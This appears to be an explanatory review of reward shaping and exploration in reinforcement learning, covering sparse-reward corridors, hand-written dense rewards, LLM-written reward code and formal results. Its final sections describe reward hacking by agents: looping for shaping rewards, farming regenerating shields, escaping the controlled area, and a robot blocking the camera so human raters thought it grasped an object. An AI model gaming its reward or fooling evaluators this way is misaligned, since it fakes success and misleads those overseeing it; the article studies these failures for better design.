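# Dense reward shaping and exploration heuristics in reinforcement learning

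## What a reward has to do, and why sparse rewards are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer has to write the rule that determines the reward. The simplest rule gives a reward only on success, and it often fails because an agent that starts out acting at random may never succeed, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. Designers have two main remedies. They can write a denser reward, which also rewards intermediate steps, or they can keep the simple reward and push the agent to explore, through bonuses for novelty or a graded series of easier tasks. Both remedies work on some problems and fail on others, and practitioners disagree about which to use.

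### The learning loop

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (the position on a chessboard, say, or the joint angles of a robot arm) and picks an action. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, it gives each available action a probability. The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards that follow, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ below 1:

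G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives at the twentieth step adds 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83, to the return at the start. With γ = 0.5 it would add about two millionths, so the agent would in effect ignore it.

The agent usually does not know in advance where an action leads or where the rewards are, so it learns by acting and adjusting to what happens. Some algorithms estimate the return that follows each action in each state and favour the actions with higher estimates. Others adjust the policy directly, making the actions that preceded high returns more probable. Both kinds learn by comparing returns, so if every return so far has been the same, they have no basis for preferring one action to another.

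### The intended task and the task reward

The intended task is what the designer wants done. The task reward is the reward the designer writes to represent that task, before adding anything to help the agent learn. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two, r* for the designer's real preferences and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises, on the grounds that real preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly.

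Even in very simple cases, a reward can fail to capture what the designer wants. An exercise in Sutton and Barto's (2018) *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describes a robot learning to escape a maze. The robot receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. Escaping in ten steps and escaping in ten thousand both earn a return of exactly 1, so the robot gains nothing by escaping faster, although the designer surely wanted it to hurry. Discounting fixes this. At γ = 0.9, an escape at step 10 is worth 0.39 and one at step 50 is worth less than 0.01. A reward of −1 for every step inside the maze also works.

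Sutton and Barto advise that a reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces and lose the game. Rewards that follow this advice tend to be sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, typically with a single positive value on success. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps, for example by rewarding the agent for getting closer to a goal. (The maze robot's −1 per step is nonzero everywhere but hardly dense in this sense, because it is the same for good and bad turns.) Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observe that practitioners seldom follow Sutton and Barto's advice and instead replace the sparse measure of success with a dense reward, because the sparse one is hard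 to learn from.

### Two jobs for one number

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) explain in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that a reward both determines which behaviour is best and guides the agent's exploration towards it. A reward can define the best behaviour perfectly but give the agent almost no help in finding it, which is why someone may knowingly replace an accurate reward with a less accurate one that guides exploration better.

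The distinction is older than their paper. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, called the two roles evaluation and guidance, and objected that conventional reinforcement learning confounds them by using one reward for both. They also noted that only limited agents can benefit from a separate guiding reward, because an agent with no limits on what it could compute or find out would do as well with the designer's own reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-chosen internal reward can make up for some of a real agent's limits.

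A reward can specify a task exactly without being the easiest one to learn from, as a small test problem used by Booth and colleagues shows. The agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger specifies this task exactly, and learning algorithms can often solve the grid with it. But many of them solve it faster if the designer also rewards the absence of thirst or penalises hunger.

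### Twenty correct choices in a row

A corridor with 20 places shows how badly a sparse reward can do the second job. At each place the agent chooses between two actions. One moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start, and which action moves it forward varies from place to place. The task reward is 1 at the far end and 0 everywhere else. This reward states the task correctly, because the best policy makes all 20 correct choices and earns the 0.83 worked out above for γ = 0.99.

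If the agent begins by choosing at random, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Attempts last two steps on average, so the first success takes about 2.1 million steps. At a thousand steps a second that is 35 minutes, which is tolerable in a simulator. Doubling the corridor to 40 places raises the number of steps to about 2.2 trillion, which would take 70 years.

The agent does not improve in the meantime. A fixed policy that is right in 19 places and wrong in one earns 0, the same as a policy that is wrong in all 20. If the agent instead picks the correct action with probability p at every place, an attempt succeeds with probability p²⁰. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.6 makes success 38 times likelier, and at p = 0.9 about one attempt in eight succeeds. The success rate therefore rises with p, slowly at first and steeply later, but the agent can only estimate it from samples.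 A thousand attempts at p = 0.5 and a thousand at p = 0.6 will almost certainly all fail. *Curious Explorer* (2021) makes this point about a similar test problem, where estimates of the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the policy) are zero under random exploration.

Theorists call such corridors combination locks. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), any algorithm that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess the whole combination at once, so its losses grow exponentially with the length of the lock. This includes ε-greedy exploration, a very common default in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated return most of the time and a random one otherwise. Before the first success, all the estimates are equal and give the agent no reason to prefer any action. *Success Probability of Exploration*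 (2016) traces a proof of the exponential scaling back to Whitehead in 1991. In *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) attribute the problem to storing only an average return per action, which leaves the agent unable to tell an action it has never tried from one it has tried many times and found poor.

The corridor is a worst case in one respect, because most real tasks have some pattern that a neural network can learn. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) points out that if the correct action is the same at every place, a network picks up the pattern from the first few and then suddenly solves the whole chain. In other respects the corridor is easier than real tasks, which usually offer more than two actions and may contain decoys. For example, a test problem in *ReversedQ* (2026) has two locks,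 one worth 0.25 and the other worth 1, so an agent that opens the poorer lock has a reason to stay there.

The same thing happens to language models. A widely used training method samples a group of answers to one question and scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a small constant, to avoid dividing by zero). If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the failures, as *LatentRevise* (2026) explains. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion parameters in nearly this position on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. After 146 steps of stable training, only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and it had gained no new ability to fix bugs. One success would not have helped much either, because each attempt ran to about ten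 rounds of commands and a single reward at the end does not show which of them mattered.

### Four answers

The most direct answer is a dense reward. If the agent receives 0.05 for each correct choice in the corridor and remembers which choices were rewarded, it will make at most one mistake per place. It then needs 230 steps in the worst case, compared with two million on average without the extra rewards. The usual way to make a reward dense is reward shaping, which means adding terms to the task reward to speed up learning. Shaping uses the designer's knowledge of what progress looks like, and designers usually have some. It also modifies the objective itself, which is why *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) singles out reward design among the aids to learning.

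An exploration bonus requires less work from the designer. The agent generates a reward for itself when it meets something novel or surprising, or when it learns, and adds this to the task reward with a weight λ, the bonus coefficient. In the corridor, the seventh place is new when the agent first reaches it, so the bonus rewards the correct choice at the sixth, just as a dense reward would. This works well because the only unseen places in the corridor lie on the way to the goal. In a building with a thousand rooms, nearly all the unseen places are off that path. Novelty is a task-agnostic objective, meaning that its definition doesn't refer to the intended task. Torne and colleagues complain that agents which purely maximise their coverage of states overexplore regions unrelated to the task.

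A curriculum trains the agent on easier tasks before the final one, which stays the same. In the corridor, the agent first starts at the last place, where a random choice succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that choice, it starts one place further back. Each stage adds one unknown choice and takes about two attempts, so the whole corridor takes about 40. Sutton and Barto trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals through a series of increasingly difficult tasks and called this shaping. (In reinforcement learning, the word now more often means added reward terms.) The corridor has an obvious order of difficulty, and the designer can start the agent anywhere in it, but some tasks lack one or both of these features.

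The last answer is to keep the guidance separate from the objective. The designer's hints influence where the agent goes and what experience it gathers, and the agent then learns its policy from that experience without treating the hints as reward. In Torne and colleagues' method, for example, human judgements steer only the exploration. A wrong hint in the corridor would waste attempts, but it would not reward the wrong choice. Sutton and Barto similarly recommend putting prior knowledge into the agent's initial value estimates rather than into the reward.

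### Where their advocates part

One dispute is about whether adding rewards changes the best policy. Suppose the agent in the corridor can collect the 0.05 rewards again each time it returns to the start. At γ = 0.99, walking to the end earns a discounted total of 1.74, including the final reward. Repeatedly walking 19 places, taking the wrong action at the twentieth and starting over earns 4.77. The better the agent learns, the more likely it is to never finish. This is a simple example of reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward as written but fails at the intended task.

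Added signals can help an agent even if they change which policy is best. A guarantee that the best policy stays the same does little for an agent that never gets near that policy, and Sutton and Barto report experiments in which limited agents came closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. How well an agent performs on the task reward within the available training time is therefore a separate question from whether the best policy is preserved, and it can be settled only by experiment.

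The methods also differ in how much work they take to design. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, training an agent, watching what it did, changing the reward and training again. A designer can reuse a novelty bonus on a new task with little rewriting, but still has to choose λ. A curriculum requires easier tasks or control over where the agent starts.

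Failures are also easier to notice with a sparse reward than with a dense one. An agent that learns nothing from a sparse reward has a reward curve that stays flat at zero, while the looping agent in the corridor has a rising curve that can look like success. Experts do not reliably catch such errors when they write the reward. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could on the hunger-and-thirst grid, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended.

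## The case for writing a dense reward by hand

A designer who wants a robot arm to stack one block on another already knows that the hand must reach the block before it can grip it, and grip it before it can lift it. A reward given only for a finished stack doesn't convey this knowledge to the agent, and neither does a bonus for novelty. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that without such knowledge, even the best general-purpose exploration strategy must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once, because the reward could be anywhere. They think this is why so many practitioners shape rewards by hand even though exploration bonuses have better theoretical guarantees.

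### A reward for stacking a block

Suppose a red cube and a green cube, each 4 cm wide, lie on a table, and the arm has to put the red cube on the green one and let go. A dense reward for this could have five terms, which the agent receives at every step of an episode of fixed length:

R = reach + grasp + lift + 2 × align + 8 × release

The reach term is 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from the fingertips to the red cube. It is about 0.1 at 30 cm, 0.54 at 10 cm and 1 at the cube, so it rises as soon as the fingertips move closer. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes distance terms like this as a common replacement for a reward given only on arrival. The tanh keeps the term between 0 and 1, which stops it from dominating the other reward terms.

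The grasp term is 1 while both fingers press on the red cube. The lift term is the red cube's height above the table divided by 4 cm, capped at 1, and it counts only during a grasp. The green cube is 4 cm tall, so the lift term stays at 1 whether the arm raises the red cube higher or lowers it into place. The align term is 1 − tanh(10e), where e is the distance between the red cube and its final position, multiplied by the lift term. Without that multiplication, the arm could earn about half of the align term by pushing the red cube along the table until it touched the green one. The release term is 1 while the red cube rests on the green one and the fingers are clear of it.

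| Situation | Reach | Grasp | Lift | 2 × align | 8 × release | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand 30 cm from the cube | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Open fingers around the cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cube gripped on the table | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cube in the air, 20 cm from its place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Cube held in its place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Cube in its place, fingers open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

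The total reward rises with each stage, so the agent never has to find more than one new skill before it earns more. The weights determine which risks are worth taking. An arm that opens its fingers loses the 4 per step it was earning for grasp, lift and align. If the cube stays put with probability q and otherwise falls and can't be recovered, letting go earns 1 + 8q per step on average, against 5 for holding on, so letting go is better when q exceeds one half. Raising the weight of 8 to 20 would lower that threshold to one fifth, and at 4 or less the arm would never gain by letting go. If the align weight were 0.1 instead of 2, carrying the cube across would be worthwhile only if the arm dropped it less than about once in 20 attempts.

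The designer also has to decide what happens after success. If success ended the episode with a single reward of 8, an arm with 50 steps left would collect 250 by holding the cube in place instead, so it would never let go. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in a simulated basketball task, where the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the agent from trying to throw it.

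Lee and colleagues also directly measured how much hand-written dense rewards help. They trained agents on 12 simulated tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, including picking up objects and inserting a peg, with the same algorithm and 50 million steps for each task. The agents succeeded 17% of the time with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and 74% of the time with the dense rewards that the benchmark's designers had written.

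### What a good estimate buys

The totals in the table amount to a rough estimate of how close each situation is to success. Gupta and colleagues analyse how much an agent can gain from such an estimate. Write V\*(s) for the most task reward that an agent can still expect to collect from state s, and Ṽ(s) for the designer's estimate of it. They assume that some number β ≥ 1 satisfies

Ṽ(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

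in every state. The estimate may therefore be too low by a factor of up to β, and a β close to 1 means a good estimate. (Their formal theorem needs only the right-hand half.)

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, modifies the standard UCBVI. UCBVI counts where each action has led so far, adds an exploration bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, and picks the actions with the highest estimated value when the bonuses count as reward. UCBVI-Shaped uses the designer's estimate, Ṽ, in two places. It scales the bonus by Ṽ, so unpromising states attract less exploration. It also caps the value assigned to a state at βṼ(s), however large the bonuses are.

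The cap shrinks the search. Suppose an agent faces two doors, each of which locks behind it, and the best achievable value is 0.9 behind the right-hand door and 0.2 behind the left-hand one. If β is 1.5, the cap behind the left-hand door is at most 0.3. The bonuses keep the right-hand door's value at 0.9 or above, so the agent stops opening the left-hand door after a limited number of tries, and the number of rooms behind it makes almost no difference. If β is 5, the cap could be as high as 1, which is above 0.9, and the agent might have to search all the rooms. The number of tries grows with (βṼmax/Δ)², where βṼmax is the highest cap anywhere and Δ is the gap between the value of the better option and the cap on the worse one, which is at least 0.6 when β is 1.5. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a maze and, with a good estimate, can ignore the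 half that does not contain the goal.

The theorem concerns regret, which is the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy over T episodes. Leaving out logarithms and a second term that grows only logarithmically with T, the bound is

Regret(T) ≲ H × βṼmax × √(|S_remain| × |A| × T)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, |A| is the number of actions and |S_remain| is the number of states that the estimate cannot rule out. The comparable bound without shaping has all the states in place of S_remain, and H in place of βṼmax. Dividing by T turns this into a rough statement about samples: to bring the average shortfall per episode below ε, the agent needs on the order of H²(βṼmax)²|S_remain||A|/ε² episodes. Ruling out half the states halves that number, and halving the highest cap divides it by four.

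These are upper bounds, so they show what a good estimate guarantees, not how much a given agent will gain. In simulated mazes, the gain depended heavily on the layout. In a corridor with the goal at one end, the shaped algorithm did far better than the standard one when the agent started in the middle, but only a little better when it started at the other end, because any exploration from there leads towards the goal.

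The theorem supports hand-written rewards less directly than the paper's title suggests. UCBVI-Shaped uses Ṽ to decide where to explore, without adding it to the reward, and still learns the policy that is best for the task reward. The stacking arm instead maximises the sum of its five reward terms. The result therefore shows that the designer's knowledge is valuable, but not that adding reward terms is a safe way to convey it. Gupta and colleagues also made their estimates by multiplying the true V\* by random factors, and no designer has the true V\*. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, likewise begins with a teacher who knows the optimal policy. A real designer more often knows the order of the steps and perhaps which are hard.

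### Twenty-one terms for Dota 2

OpenAI Five, the best-known large system trained on a hand-written dense reward, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 events that earned a reward or a penalty. Winning was worth 5, losing a hero −1, destroying an enemy barracks 6 and each unit of gold 0.006.

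Some of the weights make sense only when considered together. The designers gave killing an enemy hero a penalty of 0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, and they thought the rewards for those alone overvalued it. At the listed weights, gaining 1,000 gold earned a reward of 6, more than winning the game did.

Berner and colleagues made three further adjustments:

- They subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, since whatever helps one side hurts the other.
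- They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger over a game, and without this correction the large rewards of the last minutes would have dominated learning. At 40 minutes, 1,000 gold was worth 0.78.
- They blended each hero's own reward ρ with the team average ρ̄, as (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄. A low τ early in training told each hero more clearly which of its own actions had paid off. The aim was to reach τ = 1, where all five share everything.

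The team modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but their version did not have that guarantee. They wrote it at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. This took much less trial and error than the practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues reported.

To test what the extra terms contributed, Berner and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they trained an agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently. Its TrueSkill rating, a measure of playing strength, reached 155, compared with 100 for that opponent. But it learned much more slowly than the agent with the shaped reward and seemed to play worse early in the game.

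The two runs differed in time horizon as well as reward. The agent with the shaped reward had a horizon of about 180 seconds, which discounts a win 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its value. Early in a game, it was in effect playing for gold, health and experience. The win-only agent needed a horizon of an hour for the win to affect its early play. Unlike a robot arm, it also received its reward regularly even as a beginner, because OpenAI Five trained mostly against copies of itself and one side won every completed game. The experiment is evidence that dense rewards save training time, but it is a poor guide to tasks in which an untrained agent never succeeds.

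### Rewards for robots with legs

Walking has no single moment of success, so its rewards are usually dense from the start. Yu and colleagues give the example of a standard simulated walker, whose hand-written reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty on control effort. The survival term discourages the robot from diving headlong, which could briefly earn a high reward for forward speed. The forward term discourages it from standing still, which could be enough to survive. The control penalty discourages wasteful thrashing.

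A robot that also has a job to do needs more reward terms. Lee and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target with both hands. Their final reward covers seven subtasks and includes terms for hand contact, pushing near a set speed and keeping the package from spinning. Under an earlier version, the humanoid leaned its torso on the package and shoved. The revision multiplied the reward for forward progress by the weaker of the two hands' contact with the package, so shoving without both hands no longer earned anything.

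A language model made that revision. The rewards people wrote by hand for this package task and three other humanoid tasks had an average success rate of 8%. The strong results for hand-written rewards on tabletop tasks evidently do not carry over to long tasks that mix balance, walking and handling objects.

### Reward code written by language models

Language models can do some of the work of turning knowledge about a task into a reward. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions as code. The user supplies the simulator's source code without its reward, a short description of the task and a fitness function that scores the finished behaviour. GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate rewards. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the reward whose agent scores highest on fitness, and gives GPT-4 a log of how the value of each term in that reward changed during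 training. GPT-4 uses the log to write 16 new versions, which may rescale a term, change its formula or add another. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the whole search five times, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per task.

The Eureka paper compares the method's results with those from rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Across 29 simulated tasks, Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because the detailed results describe rewards that matched or beat the human ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another, or 24 of 29 in total. The training settings favoured the human rewards, since the benchmarks' designers had tuned the settings for those rewards. But Eureka could test hundreds of candidates against the fitness function, and the human rewards did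 not go through that search again.

Without the log of individual terms, the average score on the first benchmark fell by 28.6%. On several tasks, Ma and colleagues also started the search from a human reward. This did better than either the human reward or Eureka alone, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. If they are right, the designer's knowledge is as useful as this section has argued, but the choice of formulas and weights should be automated.

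Eureka still requires someone to specify the task. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) identifies its reliance on a human-made fitness function as a key limitation, because the system cannot define good performance on its own. Eureka also takes a lot of computation, since thousands of training updates follow each round of code-writing, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes. Some of that computation is wasted. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) shows two candidate reward functions from the same round, for a simulated four-legged robot, that differ in little more than the name of one term, "velocity reward" or "forward velocity reward".

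A fitness function that records only success also doesn't measure how the agent succeeds. When Lee and colleagues ran Eureka on the package task, the humanoid threw the package to the target. Their own system adds a model that identifies which subtasks went wrong from videos of the trained agent. This made little difference on the tabletop tasks, where their system succeeded 90% of the time and Eureka 87%. On the four humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often, but the new system followed the instructions better, scoring 0.70 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model assigned those scores from videos, which may have favored the new system because it revises its rewards using a similar model's feedback on similar videos.

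Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested a cheaper procedure with at most a few calls to a language model. The model writes a reward, the system trains an agent on it for 500 episodes, and the model revises the reward using the results and a list of common mistakes. Four of their grid-world tasks show how much the benefit varies:

| Task | Success, task reward only | Human-written reward | Model's first attempt | After revision |
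|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal, so the designer has obvious intermediate steps to reward. FourRooms only requires navigating to a single goal. The agent already reaches that goal about a quarter of the time without help, and every added reward made it perform worse.

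Feedback may explain less of the gain from revision than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three language models on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, giving the first attempt the same full description of the task's interface and the same advice about mistakes as the revisions. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong.

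Two mistakes recurred. One was misreading the interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. A complete description of the interface in the prompt prevented these errors. The other was rewarding routine behaviour too heavily. One reward for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward while completing the task only about 5% of the time.

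## How agents exploit dense rewards

An agent rewarded for progress can sometimes earn more by repeating the same progress than by finishing the task. The DoorKey agent that walked in circles is one example, and researchers have published many others since the 1990s. In some, the problem came from rewards that the designer added for intermediate steps. In others, including the most famous one, the original reward was already flawed, which can also happen with a sparse reward.

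### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose an agent stands five steps from a goal that is worth 10 and ends the episode. To help it along, the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step closer. A step away earns nothing, and γ is 0.99. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns a return of

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + 10γ⁴ ≈ 14.5

An agent that steps forward and back for ever earns 1 on every other step:

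1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

Looping earns the agent more than three times as much as finishing. It earns slightly more, 51.7, if it first walks to the last place before the goal and loops there. Its first four steps then look like those of an agent that has learned the task.

Whether looping returns more than walking to the goal depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, walking to the goal returns 10.7 and looping returns 5.3, so the same rewards do no harm. Looping returns more once γ exceeds about 0.96. Designers often raise γ to make an agent plan further ahead, and here that change alone would break the reward. Increasing the goal reward is an awkward fix, because it would have to be about 49 at γ = 0.99 and about 499 at γ = 0.999. A penalty of 1 for each step away from the goal works better, cutting the value of the loop to about 0.5. Potential-based shaping removes the incentive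 to loop altogether.

### Added rewards that agents collected instead

The oldest well-known case is from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), which trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An early version rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in a stable circle, collecting a reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer. A steady circle also helps keep a bicycle upright, so the agent had little incentive to try anything else.

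An agent can exploit an added reward without repeating a loop of actions. In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another, with a reward for raising the underside of the first brick. The arm learned to turn the brick upside down, which raises the underside without lifting the brick. Rewarding the height of the brick's centre would have prevented this, since turning a brick over leaves its centre at about the same height.

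*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them newly told by the researchers involved. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped to build a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each soldier. The designers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy units, counting both hit points and shield points. Some enemies' shields recover over time, so the agents learned to let enemies live and damage their shields again. For example, killing an enemy with 100 hit points and 50 shield points immediately would yield 150 points of damage, but stripping its shield and waiting would yield another 50 each time the shield recovered.

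The hardest of these cases to fix is NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that rewarding success alone gives them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or descend. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

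Dharna and colleagues argue that shaping rewards are particularly vulnerable to this kind of exploitation because they can change which behaviour is best. The bicycle, brick and shield examples support this claim. In all three, the designer could have described success correctly, and the exploit would have earned nothing without the shaping reward.

### Rewards that were wrong from the start

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example of reward hacking, in which an agent was trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race.

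The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to return just as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% higher on average than human players. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that it raced better than people.

The boat's score came with the game, and OpenAI's researchers mistook it for a measure of the task. DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which would make the boat similar to the bicycle. OpenAI's own account doesn't support that comparison, because nobody started with a reward for winning and added targets to speed up learning. The researchers would have had to write a correct sparse reward, since removing the points for hitting targets would not have left one.

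The targets were harmful only because of their placement and because they reappeared. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agent would probably not have circled on a course with a different layout or without the lagoon. A designer can't find such a flaw by reading the reward function alone.

Agents also exploit rewards given only for success. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early StarCraft experiments in which his team trained agents without reward shaping. The rewards rose because the agents had learned to run outside the area in which the training software controlled them, where the game's fairly competent built-in computer player took over and fought the battle. The team had initially thought the agents were learning to fight. They fixed the problem by changing how the software handled the boundary.

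In a robotics experiment, people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which a robot came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had grasped the object. A single reward at the end of each attempt would not have helped if the person giving it saw the same view. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

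In a game of hide-and-seek, agents exploited a reward that matched the task. The hiders were rewarded for staying hidden, but the first version of the playground had no edges, so they picked up a wall and ran away from the seekers forever, holding it behind them as a screen. The researchers fixed this by enclosing the playground and adding a reward term that penalized leaving it.

### What makes a reward hackable

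Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition that covers all these cases. They compare two rewards, the true one, which stands for what the designer wants, and the proxy that the agent learns from. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one of them and J₂(π) for its expected return under the other. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

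J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and an agent that improves on the proxy can't do worse on the true reward, however it is trained.

Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The true reward is 1 for each of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Ignoring differences in the rooms' importance can also be safe or unsafe. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen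 are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or does not. If it can act at random, almost no proxies are unhackable. For example, when the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The first robot therefore ranks higher on the proxy despite earning less true reward.

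Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Among all policies that may randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof rests on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy does so. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are these counts. Under one reward, the points with a given return lie on a flat surface, and the points with higher returns lie on parallel surfaces to one side. A second reward has its own set of parallel surfaces. If the two sets are tilted relative to each other, moving in some direction raises the return under one reward and lowers it under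 the other. The points for policies that can randomise fill a solid region, so the agent can always move a little way in that direction.

Considering only policies within a fixed margin of the best one does not make a nontrivial unhackable proxy possible, because those policies still fill a region, however small the margin. The same is true of nearly deterministic policies. Such a proxy is possible only for a set that contains no such region, such as a finite list. Skalse and colleagues give a theorem that every finite list of policies allows a nontrivial unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a later paper on a related problem, corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them as the true reward does, reverse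 them or make them equal, and none of these gives a new and useful proxy.

Neither theorem distinguishes between sparse and dense rewards, and a sparse reward for the wrong outcome is as hackable as a dense one. The first theorem does show that being roughly right is not enough to make a dense reward safe. Unless the added terms leave the ranking of policies unchanged, some policy change that increases the new reward will decrease the original one.

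Agents might never take that step, though. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, even if training would never reach them. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change.

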